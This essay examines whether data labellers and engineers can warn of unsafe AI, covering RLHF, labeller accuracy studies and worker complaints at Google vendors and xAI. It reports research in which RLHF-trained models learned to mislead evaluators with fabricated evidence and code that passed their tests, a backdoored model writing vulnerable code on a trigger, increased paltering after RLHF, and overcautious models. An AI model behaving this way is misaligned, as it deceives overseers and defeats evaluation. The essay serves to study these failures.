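# Data Labellers and Engineers as an Early Warning System for Unsafe AI

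## What do data labellers and engineers see before anyone else?

Data labellers are paid, usually through a contractor, to rate, rank, write or correct the outputs of AI models. Companies and researchers also call them raters, annotators or data workers. Their judgments are used directly in training, and they and the engineers who build and test the models read a model's outputs before any customer does. If a model gives dangerous medical advice or coaches somebody through a violent plan, a labeller may well be the first person to read that output. Labellers and engineers could therefore serve as an early warning system for unsafe AI, noticing problems before regulators, the public and often the company's own managers do.

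Noticing a problem early is not enough to warn anyone, however. Labellers record most of what they notice as numbers, which go into a training program rather than to someone who could delay a release.

### From training to release

After the first round of training at a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, a new model can do little but continue a text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the half-sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. "Post-training" is the name for everything that turns such a model into an assistant. Labellers contribute to it by writing sample answers and comparing answers that the model has produced. They therefore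 see versions of the model that no customer will ever use, including bad habits that later training removes. But they see only one prompt at a time, so they don't get an overview of the model's behaviour.

Other contract workers deliberately try to provoke bad answers, which is called red-teaming. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, according to which outside "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who choose between outputs, evaluate them and probe the model for safety vulnerabilities. The documentation for Claude 4 has a similar passage. A tester may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would take months to come across. But because she went looking for it, she can't easily tell how often it would happen unprovoked, which is probably the first thing a manager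 will want to know.

Engineers who run training and evaluations mostly see averages and curves over thousands of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first experiments, the model's scores on some public language tests fell, even though labellers preferred the new style of answer. No labeller could have noticed this, because it required seeing both the test scores and the labellers' overall preferences. Engineers also know things that don't appear in any output, such as which tests the company skipped and what managers decided after reading the results.

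After release, product staff watch launch data such as usage figures and complaints. Another group of contractors reads real conversations to help improve later versions. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of people for this. A Project Lily reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt (sometimes a whole conversation), summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that the ratings run from one to seven. The reviewer doesn't see a username, but sometimes sees a "user memories summary", which can include where the user may live. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a filter for personal details, but concedes that the filter makes mistakes.

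In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) relayed contract workers' claims that the chats they reviewed included phone numbers and email addresses. Two of the workers said they had seen selfies. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits what personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it.

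The chat reviewer is the closest of all these people to actual harm. She may read messages from someone in crisis and have some idea of who and where that person is, but she can reach them only through the company. The Project Lily guide does instruct contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information.

### How a preference becomes a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps, and Lambert's outline of the method is still much the same.

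First, labellers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 such examples. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score predicting how much people would prefer it. The last step involved no labellers. The main model answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

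In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) counts four steps because he starts from the rankings and treats merging several labellers' votes on the same output as a separate step. RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI systems now supply part of the feedback, though Lambert reports that frontier developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

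The reward model rests on a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes out. Let $r(A)$ be the reward score of answer A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half if the two scores are equal, and about 0.73 if A is one point ahead. Training starts from the labellers' choices and searches for scores that would have made those choices likely.

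### Why a rating is not a warning

Suppose a user asks how many painkillers she can take for a bad back. Answer A is friendly and clear but recommends a dose that would damage the liver. Answer B is correct but stiff. Nine out of ten labellers prefer A. The tenth, a former nurse, prefers B because she recognises that the dose in A is dangerous.

To match a 90% preference the scores must satisfy $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.9$, which gives

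$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

So the dangerous answer ends up 2.2 points ahead, and the last step of RLHF pushes the model towards answers like it. (A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, so the gap on any single pair will differ somewhat.) The nurse's vote did keep the best-fitting gap finite, since it would have had no upper limit if all ten had preferred A. But a vote for B from someone who merely disliked A's exclamation marks would have had the same effect. The formula has no term for the nurse's reason, which somebody at the company urgently needs to hear.

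That version at least keeps all ten votes. Under a majority vote, A wins and the nurse's vote is lost. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the normal result of current methods, in which disagreement "collapses into the majority signal". *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. Training on every rating was about 53% more effective at reducing toxic output than training on the majority vote, and nearly six times as effective as full consensus. So dissenting votes seem to carry information about harm. But one experiment on toxicity is weak evidence about rarer dangers, and a dissenting vote doesn't show why the labeller disagreed.

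Whether a developer wants labellers to dissent depends on what it thinks their role is. In Coyne's extension model, labellers try to answer as the system's designers would, so designers who disagree with a labeller "have no reason at all not to overrule" her. In his evidence model, a labeller's judgment is independent evidence about whether an output is harmful, so it would be irrational to ignore it.

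A score gap also can't show that both answers were bad. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as Lambert notes, so a choice between dreadful and slightly less dreadful looks the same as one between good and excellent. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens in a widely used Anthropic dataset, for which crowdworkers had tried to draw harmful answers out of a model and then picked the more harmful of two. The study reviewed by hand about 4,200 conversations containing the answer preferred as "harmless". In 43.7% of them, that answer was harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to say anything useful, and only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or explanation. The dataset also had no severity labels, so a prompt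 about alphabet soup counted as much as one about violent crime. The dataset dates from 2022, and current models would probably do better on the same prompts, but a pairwise loss still can't register that both answers are bad.

Labelling instructions can lead to high ratings for unsafe answers. Labellers producing InstructGPT's training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the team reversed this order only for the final evaluations. A labeller could therefore follow the training instructions correctly and still rank a dangerous answer first because it did what the user wanted.

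The InstructGPT labelling form let labellers do more than rank outputs. They also gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, including whether it contained sexual or violent content, encouraged or failed to discourage violence, terrorism or self-harm, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. The form had a Skip button, and researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. The yes/no answers were close to flags, which are marks or notes a worker uses to say that an output needs attention. But the reward model was trained only on the rankings. The team used the yes/no answers to compare models, and most of the categories came up too rarely for the differences to be statistically significant, though even one output with harmful advice could be enough for a warning system.

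An earlier version of the task included a plain "potentially harmful" judgment. The team dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. That was sensible if the aim was consistent data, but it also removed the natural place for labellers to record a hunch.

A more recent research form records these things separately. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), paid participants looked at two actions an AI agent might take and marked whether each leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They then chose which action they preferred overall and had to write down why. On a form like that, the nurse could vote for B, tick a box against A and add a sentence about the liver, though somebody would still have to read it.

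### Developer, vendor, labeller

At least one other company usually stands between the nurse and anyone who could hold back the model. This company, the vendor, is the outsourcing firm or platform that supplies the labellers and sells the data to the developer. The chain can be short. The InstructGPT team found its contractors, about 40 people, through Upwork and Scale AI and worked closely with them. Project Lily has a longer chain, in which the vendor Mercor organises the reviewers' work for OpenAI through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, according to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of Cox's report.

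Lambert describes the trade from the developer's side. The buyer and vendor settle a contract, then agree on intricate instructions full of corner cases. The data arrives in weekly batches, over six weeks in his example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000. The training team throws out much of the early batches for poor quality and hopes the model will visibly improve by week four or five. So the two companies have reason to talk throughout, but they talk about whether the data is good for training. If a stray note about liver damage reached the team at all, it would arrive during what Lambert calls a high-stakes time for them.

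Labellers know much less about what their work is for. The Insider points out that the Project Lily material does not name the model in training. A Guardian investigation from September 2025, reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas. A recruiter approached her about work as a "writing analyst", and she learned only on her first day that she would be rating and moderating the output of AI, including Google's Gemini. Two people who had worked for Outlier told The Tynan Files, a newsletter, that their contracts forbade them to tell anyone what they did there. A worker under such a clause may reasonably wonder whom she is allowed to tell about what she sees, though two replies to a newsletter prove little about the trade as a whole.

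The labeller has read an answer that quite possibly nobody at the vendor or the developer has read. The vendor knows who she is but may never learn how the finished model behaves. If the vendor hires and manages her, the developer may not know her name, though it knows the model.

### Four steps, and what gets lost

For any warning to work, someone has to see the problem, recognise it as a problem and report it, and then someone with authority has to act. Each step depends on the one before, so the odds multiply. The figures here are invented, purely to show the arithmetic. Say the chance is 0.8 that a dangerous behaviour comes up in front of a worker, 0.5 that she recognises it, 0.3 that she then reports it, and 0.5 that whoever receives the report acts:

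$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.06$$

Although none of the four steps looks hopeless, the warning gets through only 6 times in 100. Improving some steps would help much more than improving others. Raising visibility from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0 would increase the overall chance only to 0.075, while doubling the chance of a report to 0.6 would double the overall chance to 0.12.

Having more witnesses helps, up to a point. A single worker sees, recognises and reports the problem with probability 0.12. With ten such workers, independent of one another, the chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 0.72. But if all their reports go to one person, who acts half the time, the chance of action is 0.36, and adding labellers can't raise it above 0.5. Real labellers also aren't independent, because they work from the same instructions and can all miss the same problem,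 as all nine of the nurse's colleagues missed the same dose.

### Flags, internal reports and whistleblowing

"Reporting" covers acts that differ greatly in seriousness. Someone who flags a piece of text is not accusing anybody. If the nurse ticks "gives harmful advice", she has flagged the answer, though a low rating would not have been a flag. If a supervisor passes the flag to someone with the authority to act on it, the supervisor has escalated it. An internal report raises a concern within the company through a manager, hotline, compliance office or board. It can be about conduct as well as outputs. For example, an engineer might write to the compliance office that the dosing error has turned up in three rounds of tests and that the launch date hasn't moved. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.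 The terms overlap, so the engineer's letter to compliance may already be whistleblowing as well as an internal report. The same letter to a regulator would be whistleblowing but not an internal report.

For a labeller, it is unclear what counts as reporting internally, because her contract may be with a vendor or with a recruiter that supplies the vendor. If she reports a concern to her manager there, she is telling a company that did not train the model and cannot withdraw it, and the developer may never hear of it. If she writes directly to the developer, she bypasses her own employer and may break a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids her to share confidential information.

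## How well can a labeller recognise an unsafe output?

The four-step calculation above used an invented 0.5 for the chance that a worker recognises a dangerous output that she sees. Researchers have measured something close to this chance, mostly on tasks that differ a little from a labeller's ordinary work, and found values from about 30% to 70%.

Two numbers describe how well somebody spots danger. The hit rate is the share of unsafe outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that she flags by mistake:

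$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe outputs flagged}}{\text{all unsafe outputs}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{safe outputs flagged}}{\text{all safe outputs}}$$

A labeller's hit rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately. A labeller who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, but her flags don't distinguish unsafe outputs from safe ones. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare unsafe outputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and a labeller has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. She flags 80 unsafe outputs and 495 safe ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 are unsafe, about one flag in 63 is correct, even though her hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed.

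Catching more unsafe outputs usually means raising more false alarms. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested several automatic filters on a large set of labelled answers. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5% of the unsafe answers and flagged 0.2% of the safe ones, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% and flagged 10.7%. OpenAI's filter covers only five broad categories of harm, which probably explains part of the gap. Labellers also have a threshold for flagging, so a vendor that scolds them for unnecessary flags will probably get fewer false alarms but more misses.

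### What a majority misses

The data in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allow a rough estimate of how well ordinary raters recognise unsafe outputs. The team took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 American raters answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label.

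The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the experts called about half of the conversations unsafe, which is roughly what the sampling aimed for, the crowd recognised 40% of those and wrongly flagged 8% of the ones the experts called safe.

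This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts also write the rating guidelines, so a "hit" partly means agreeing with company policy. The policy covered things like promoting a brand or taking a political side, which hardly anyone would call dangerous, so some of the crowd's misses were surely trivial.

The crowd also gave more warnings than its majority vote suggests, since a third of individual ratings were "unsafe". Suppose five labellers judge an output independently, and each catches 40% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If three must agree to raise a flag, the group catches only 32% of unsafe outputs, fewer than one labeller would alone, but wrongly flags just 0.9% of safe ones. If any one labeller can raise a flag, the group catches 92% of unsafe outputs but also flags 41% of safe ones. Majority voting improves the hit rate only when each labeller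 catches more than half of unsafe outputs. So a company that wants warnings needs a separate rule for them, and someone to check the flags for false alarms.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Labellers do even worse when the wrong answer comes with a convincing argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

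The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions.

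For the passage questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the team rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests.

The "false positive rate" that Wen and colleagues report is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Those count as misses here, so the hit rate is 100% minus the false positive rate.

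| Task and reward | Hit rate before RLHF | Hit rate after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before | All judgments that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the first task, the evaluators did worse than chance. The programmers put slightly more effort into the later outputs than the earlier ones, spending more time on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

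The evaluators' comments help to explain the drop. Before RLHF, the model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsense, and its arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, the made-up evidence looked authoritative and the arguments were consistent. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

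#### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems serious enough to change what the experiment means. The training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't reward an answer for being right. Under these conditions, the model being trained could learn little except how to sound convincing.

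They then re-ran the passage task with the general reward, using a newer model, full passages and a few other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model may therefore explain part of the original result. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

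Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgments, and they found nothing to suggest that those judgments were wrong. People with money at stake accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators in a hurry miss persuasive errors. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF, done competently, produces such errors, though Chandna and colleagues think the risk is plausible.

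A later result points the same way as the original. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked also became more common, including weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results don't show how many human labellers would have noticed the misleading language if asked to look for it.

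Wen and colleagues got the clearest improvement against persuasion by rewarding a model for actually being correct, which made it mislead people far less often when it was wrong. Software that inspects a model's internals did little better than guessing on their models, although a similar detector had almost perfectly caught a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. They also list ways AI could help evaluators directly, such as writing critiques or generating tests, but note that researchers had seldom tried these on misleading errors.

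### Too little time

The passages in Wen's experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that properly, but the evaluators had three. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can evidently do the task under those conditions. But nobody judged the same outputs under both the three-minute limit and a longer one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much extra time would have raised the hit rate.

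The DICES raters had no time limit and spent a median of 120 seconds on each conversation. That is 7.5 seconds for each of the 16 safety questions, including the time spent reading the conversation. Aroyo and colleagues reasonably treated very fast answers as a sign of careless work, but two minutes is also not long to notice something the questions don't mention.

More time should help most when the labeller can use it to check the output, such as by looking up a dose or running a program. It won't help a labeller who doesn't know there is anything to check.

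### Missing expertise

The nurse in the earlier example caught the painkiller dose because she had medical knowledge that her nine colleagues lacked, and they could not have made up for that by being more careful. The usual remedy is expert routing, which means sending an output to a person with the relevant training. AI can also help. *ExpGuard* (2026) gathers 2,275 financial, medical and legal items to test whether filters detect harm hidden in specialist jargon. A group of AI models labelled the items first, and finance experts then checked the financial ones. Agreement between the models and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers.

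So a labeller with a good AI assistant might catch a lot of harm in specialist subjects that she would otherwise miss. But experts who check an existing label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and the team didn't have the resources for the same check in medicine and law. The test also doesn't cover chemistry, where an untrained labeller may be unable to tell a workable recipe for something dangerous from nonsense.

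Routing outputs to experts also assumes that the experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one factor, they agreed less than they would have by chance.

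The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a warning would matter most, and least about attention-deficit disorder. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another worried about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave most weight to culture. Three is a very small sample, and they rated isolated texts without the history and body language they would normally rely on. Still, there is no table for how directive a chatbot should be with someone who feels hopeless, as there is for the safe dose of a painkiller. If one psychiatrist thinks an answer could get someone killed and two find it warm and helpful, averaging their ratings gives a mediocre score that matches none of their judgements.

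Labellers described as "experts" also sometimes know less than the word suggests. The "domain experts" for *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of 19,422 YouTube videos, were ten communication and media students who had trained extensively on a list of harm categories. That kind of training should help people apply the list more consistently, but it doesn't teach them subjects such as pharmacology.

### Unclear instructions

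Sometimes labellers miss harm because nobody has told them what counts as harm. When Anthropic collected its Helpful and Harmless dataset, it gave crowdworkers no definition of harm because it hoped for more varied material, which it got. Chehbouni and colleagues audited the dataset and sorted the prompts into ten clusters. Most workers had understood harm as something racist, violent or illegal, but one cluster consisted of prompts that could hardly lead to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

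A vague definition of harm leads labellers both to miss unsafe outputs and to flag safe ones. A worker who thinks of harm as slurs and crime will accept a polite answer that contains a dangerous dose, while another flags a joke about farts. The problem can also carry over into a model trained on the data. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, where workers were trying to provoke the model, than in the helpful part. When Chehbouni's team trained small models on the full dataset, the models became overcautious, and in effect raised more false alarms on questions that mentioned some groups than on questions that mentioned others.

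Ji and colleagues used a much more detailed scheme, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. "Severe" meant widespread, lasting harm that would take national or international resources to repair. Their team of more than 28 labellers worked jointly with AI, which they say made the labels considerably more consistent than in an earlier dataset. But the labellers still sometimes disagreed about which category an answer belonged to, and finer categories overlapped more. Consistent labels can also be wrong, because if the AI makes a systematic mistake, labellers who rely on it will consistently make the same one.

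A detailed policy can also leave gaps. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a varied group of 637 people rated 1,000 images that an AI had made from deliberately provocative prompts. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images. They missed many that the larger group considered biased, though they did better on violent and sexually explicit ones. Training in a policy probably helps people find what the policy describes, but there is much less evidence that it helps them notice anything else.

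### When the dissenter is right

When nine labellers vote "safe" and one votes "unsafe", the company has to decide whether the tenth made a mistake or noticed a problem the others missed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement. A labeller may have misunderstood the task, for instance by judging the user's question when the instructions asked about the model's answer. The rule may be unclear; for example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. Labellers may also hold different values. Better training and quality control can address misunderstandings, and clearer wording can address unclear rules, but when values conflict, someone has to decide whose view should count.

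To tell these apart without asking anyone, they use software that detects which of 483 safety-related concepts a text mentions, then identifies which of those concepts lead a particular labeller to say "unsafe". The resulting profiles predicted AI labellers' decisions with over 80% accuracy, and the team also used them to compare the human raters in DICES.

The nurse doesn't fit any of the three causes. She understood the task and the rule, and she wants to prevent liver damage as much as her colleagues do, but she knows more than they do. Her profile probably wouldn't reveal this, because an answer with a safe dose and one with a dangerous dose mention the same concepts. Oesterling and colleagues avoid asking for reasons because it is expensive and people often misreport why they decided something. Both are fair points, but if the nurse writes "this dose destroys the liver", anyone can check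 that claim, so it doesn't matter much whether she has reported her thought process accurately.

Some disagreement between raters is noise. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. A company can run checks like these without considering whether a rater agreed with the majority. If it drops people merely for disagreeing, it may well lose raters such as nurses, whose expertise helps them recognise dangers that others miss.

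Random mistakes also tend to cancel out across many raters, so carelessness is a poor explanation when the same sort of person keeps objecting to the same sort of content. Rastogi and colleagues recruited raters evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, then simulated panels of five drawn either from one group or from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged as biased between 24 and 28 images that panels of everyone else would have passed. Panels of White raters missed 17 that panels of everyone else flagged. The policy-trained raters and two automatic filters all agreed that 307 of the 450 images in the bias category were safe.

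Those numbers overstate the everyday problem, since the team chose images that had split earlier raters. The average differences between groups were also small. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters were asked how harmful *others* would find the image, that probability fell to 0.53 and scores rose overall. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that raters saw more harm to others than to themselves. So the wording of one question can change both how many warnings labellers give and which labellers give them.

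People outside a group sometimes see more harm in content about it than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how group members and outsiders rated the toxicity of content about the group. Outsiders more often missed harm in content about Asian people, but in content about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people they more often saw harm where group members saw none. The minority view may therefore be the less alarmed one, and it isn't necessarily right.

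Hiring one labeller from each demographic group probably wouldn't solve this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than broad demographics did. The main advantage of demographics is that they are cheaper to collect. AI stand-ins for labellers don't look like a solution yet either. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to rate images as a member of a given group would, its scores correlated with that group's at only about 0.23, though a larger model might do better.

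An early warning system should keep a labeller's dissenting vote, ask for the reason, and check the reason if it is a factual claim. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related argument that disagreement should be preserved because a majority vote can mismeasure harm for the people most exposed to it.

### What no single labeller can see

Even a labeller with perfect judgment can judge only the outputs she sees. Suppose a model recommends seeing a specialist to 60% of men who describe a certain pain, and to 40% of women. Each answer is defensible on its own. Someone would have to compare about 100 answers to men with 100 to women to be reasonably sure of the difference, and a labeller who sees a random mix of prompts cannot do that.

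Rare failures are hard to recognise for a similar reason. If a model encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 10,000, a labeller who reads 50 conversations a day will take 200 working days to read that many, and will still have only a 63% chance of having seen the problem. If she does see it, she will most likely see it once and take it for a fluke. A hundred colleagues may each have seen a case and done the same. The pattern is visible only when their flags are combined, which nobody can do if each of them just gave a low rating and moved on.

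Other harms take longer to appear than any rating task lasts. The DICES conversations had at most five turns, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated single answers, although the consequences of bad mental-health support can take months or years to appear. A chatbot that slowly draws someone away from her friends may never write a message that looks wrong by itself. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can also ask for them in pieces, from several accounts, so that each labeller sees an ordinary chemistry question.

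Some failures appear only under particular conditions. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A labeller whose prompts never contain the trigger will see only competent code and will correctly rate it highly.

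## What has happened when labellers gave warning?

A labeller who recognises a danger still has to report it, and somebody has to act on the report. The best-known cases since 2023 involve raters of Google's AI products, labellers at xAI, and workers in Nairobi who annotated video from Meta's smart glasses. The public learned of all these cases because workers took their complaints outside the company, mostly to journalists. Only the xAI workers described a danger that later grew into a major scandal. In the other cases workers lost their jobs, though it is disputed or unproven that this was for speaking out.

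### The letter about Bard

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the vendor Appen and had rated Google's products for about ten years, wrote to a US Senate hearing on AI regulation. He warned that raters had to review answers so fast that Bard, the Google chatbot later replaced with Gemini, could become a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Google had just opened Bard to 180 countries and territories.

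Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed six contract workers and saw documents that supported much of his complaint. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Raters with no relevant training judged answers about medication doses and state laws, and one example in their instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Raters had to watch for misleading content, but only by using their "current knowledge or quick web search". They did not need to check facts rigorously when rating helpfulness, so they could follow the instructions and still approve a wrong dose.

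The raters could reach Google only through a comments box on each task. They didn't know which system had written the answers or where their feedback went. Stackhouse also said that an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, that ratings don't directly change a model's output, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. That may well be true, but if a single rating has so little effect, a rater who spotted a dangerous dose had to rely on the comments box to get it corrected.

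In June, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues, citing "business conditions", although it had just offered them bonuses to work longer hours. The six filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise, alleging that Appen had dismissed them for organising and because of the letter. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Stackhouse belonged, said that the charge named Google and Appen as joint employers. Google replied that it was "simply not the employer" and that the dispute was between the workers and Appen, which did not answer Alba's questions. Appen rehired all six before the end of the month and, according to the union, gave them back pay. The quick settlement did not establish whether Appen had dismissed them because of the letter, and it did not address the three-minute deadlines.

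Errors of the kind Stackhouse feared later appeared publicly in other Google products. In 2024 Google's AI recommended gluing cheese to pizza and eating one rock a day. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes a more serious case, in which the Guardian found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, misinterpreted liver test results in a way that could lead seriously ill people to think they were fine. Google then removed those answers. There is no evidence that rushed ratings caused either error, but the second closely resembles what a hurried rater without medical training would miss.

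Alba also reported a complaint made internally. Accenture, another of Google's vendors, had moved some of its Bard writers to reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. After one of them complained to human resources, Accenture abruptly ended the project for the American team, while some of their counterparts in Manila went on working on Bard. The complaint got the American workers away from the material, but it's hard to see how that helped anyone find out whether the model handled such prompts safely.

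### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

Google also gets raters through GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. In 2023 GlobalLogic began supplying "super raters", according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. They included writers and teachers, and reviewed and rewrote answers from Gemini and AI Overviews. By mid-2024 some were unhappy enough to talk to the press. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic told The Christian Science Monitor that the company had not treated them as respected professionals. One of them, Dr Harbin, had taken the work hoping to create more ethical guidelines for AI.

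In 2025 a large group of raters lost their jobs without warning. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reported more than 200 dismissals in August, at GlobalLogic and other staffing companies, while AFP counted almost 250 at GlobalLogic in September. Workers alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. They also alleged that GlobalLogic had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones since the protests began, and that the raters were training a system that might eventually replace them. Google had said during the Appen dispute that its suppliers decide on their workers' pay, hours and "employment changes".

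The protests were about pay and conditions rather than any particular dangerous answer, so they are weak evidence of how GlobalLogic treats safety warnings. Still, a rater who has watched 200 colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about pay will probably hesitate to complain about anything else. And if the company did replace experienced raters with cheaper ones, it lost the people most likely to recognise a subtle error.

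### Sexual images at xAI

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a human data team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label the outputs of the chatbot Grok. In spring 2025, the company asked members of the team to sign a waiver accepting that they would see "sensitive, violent, sexual" and otherwise disturbing content. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network.

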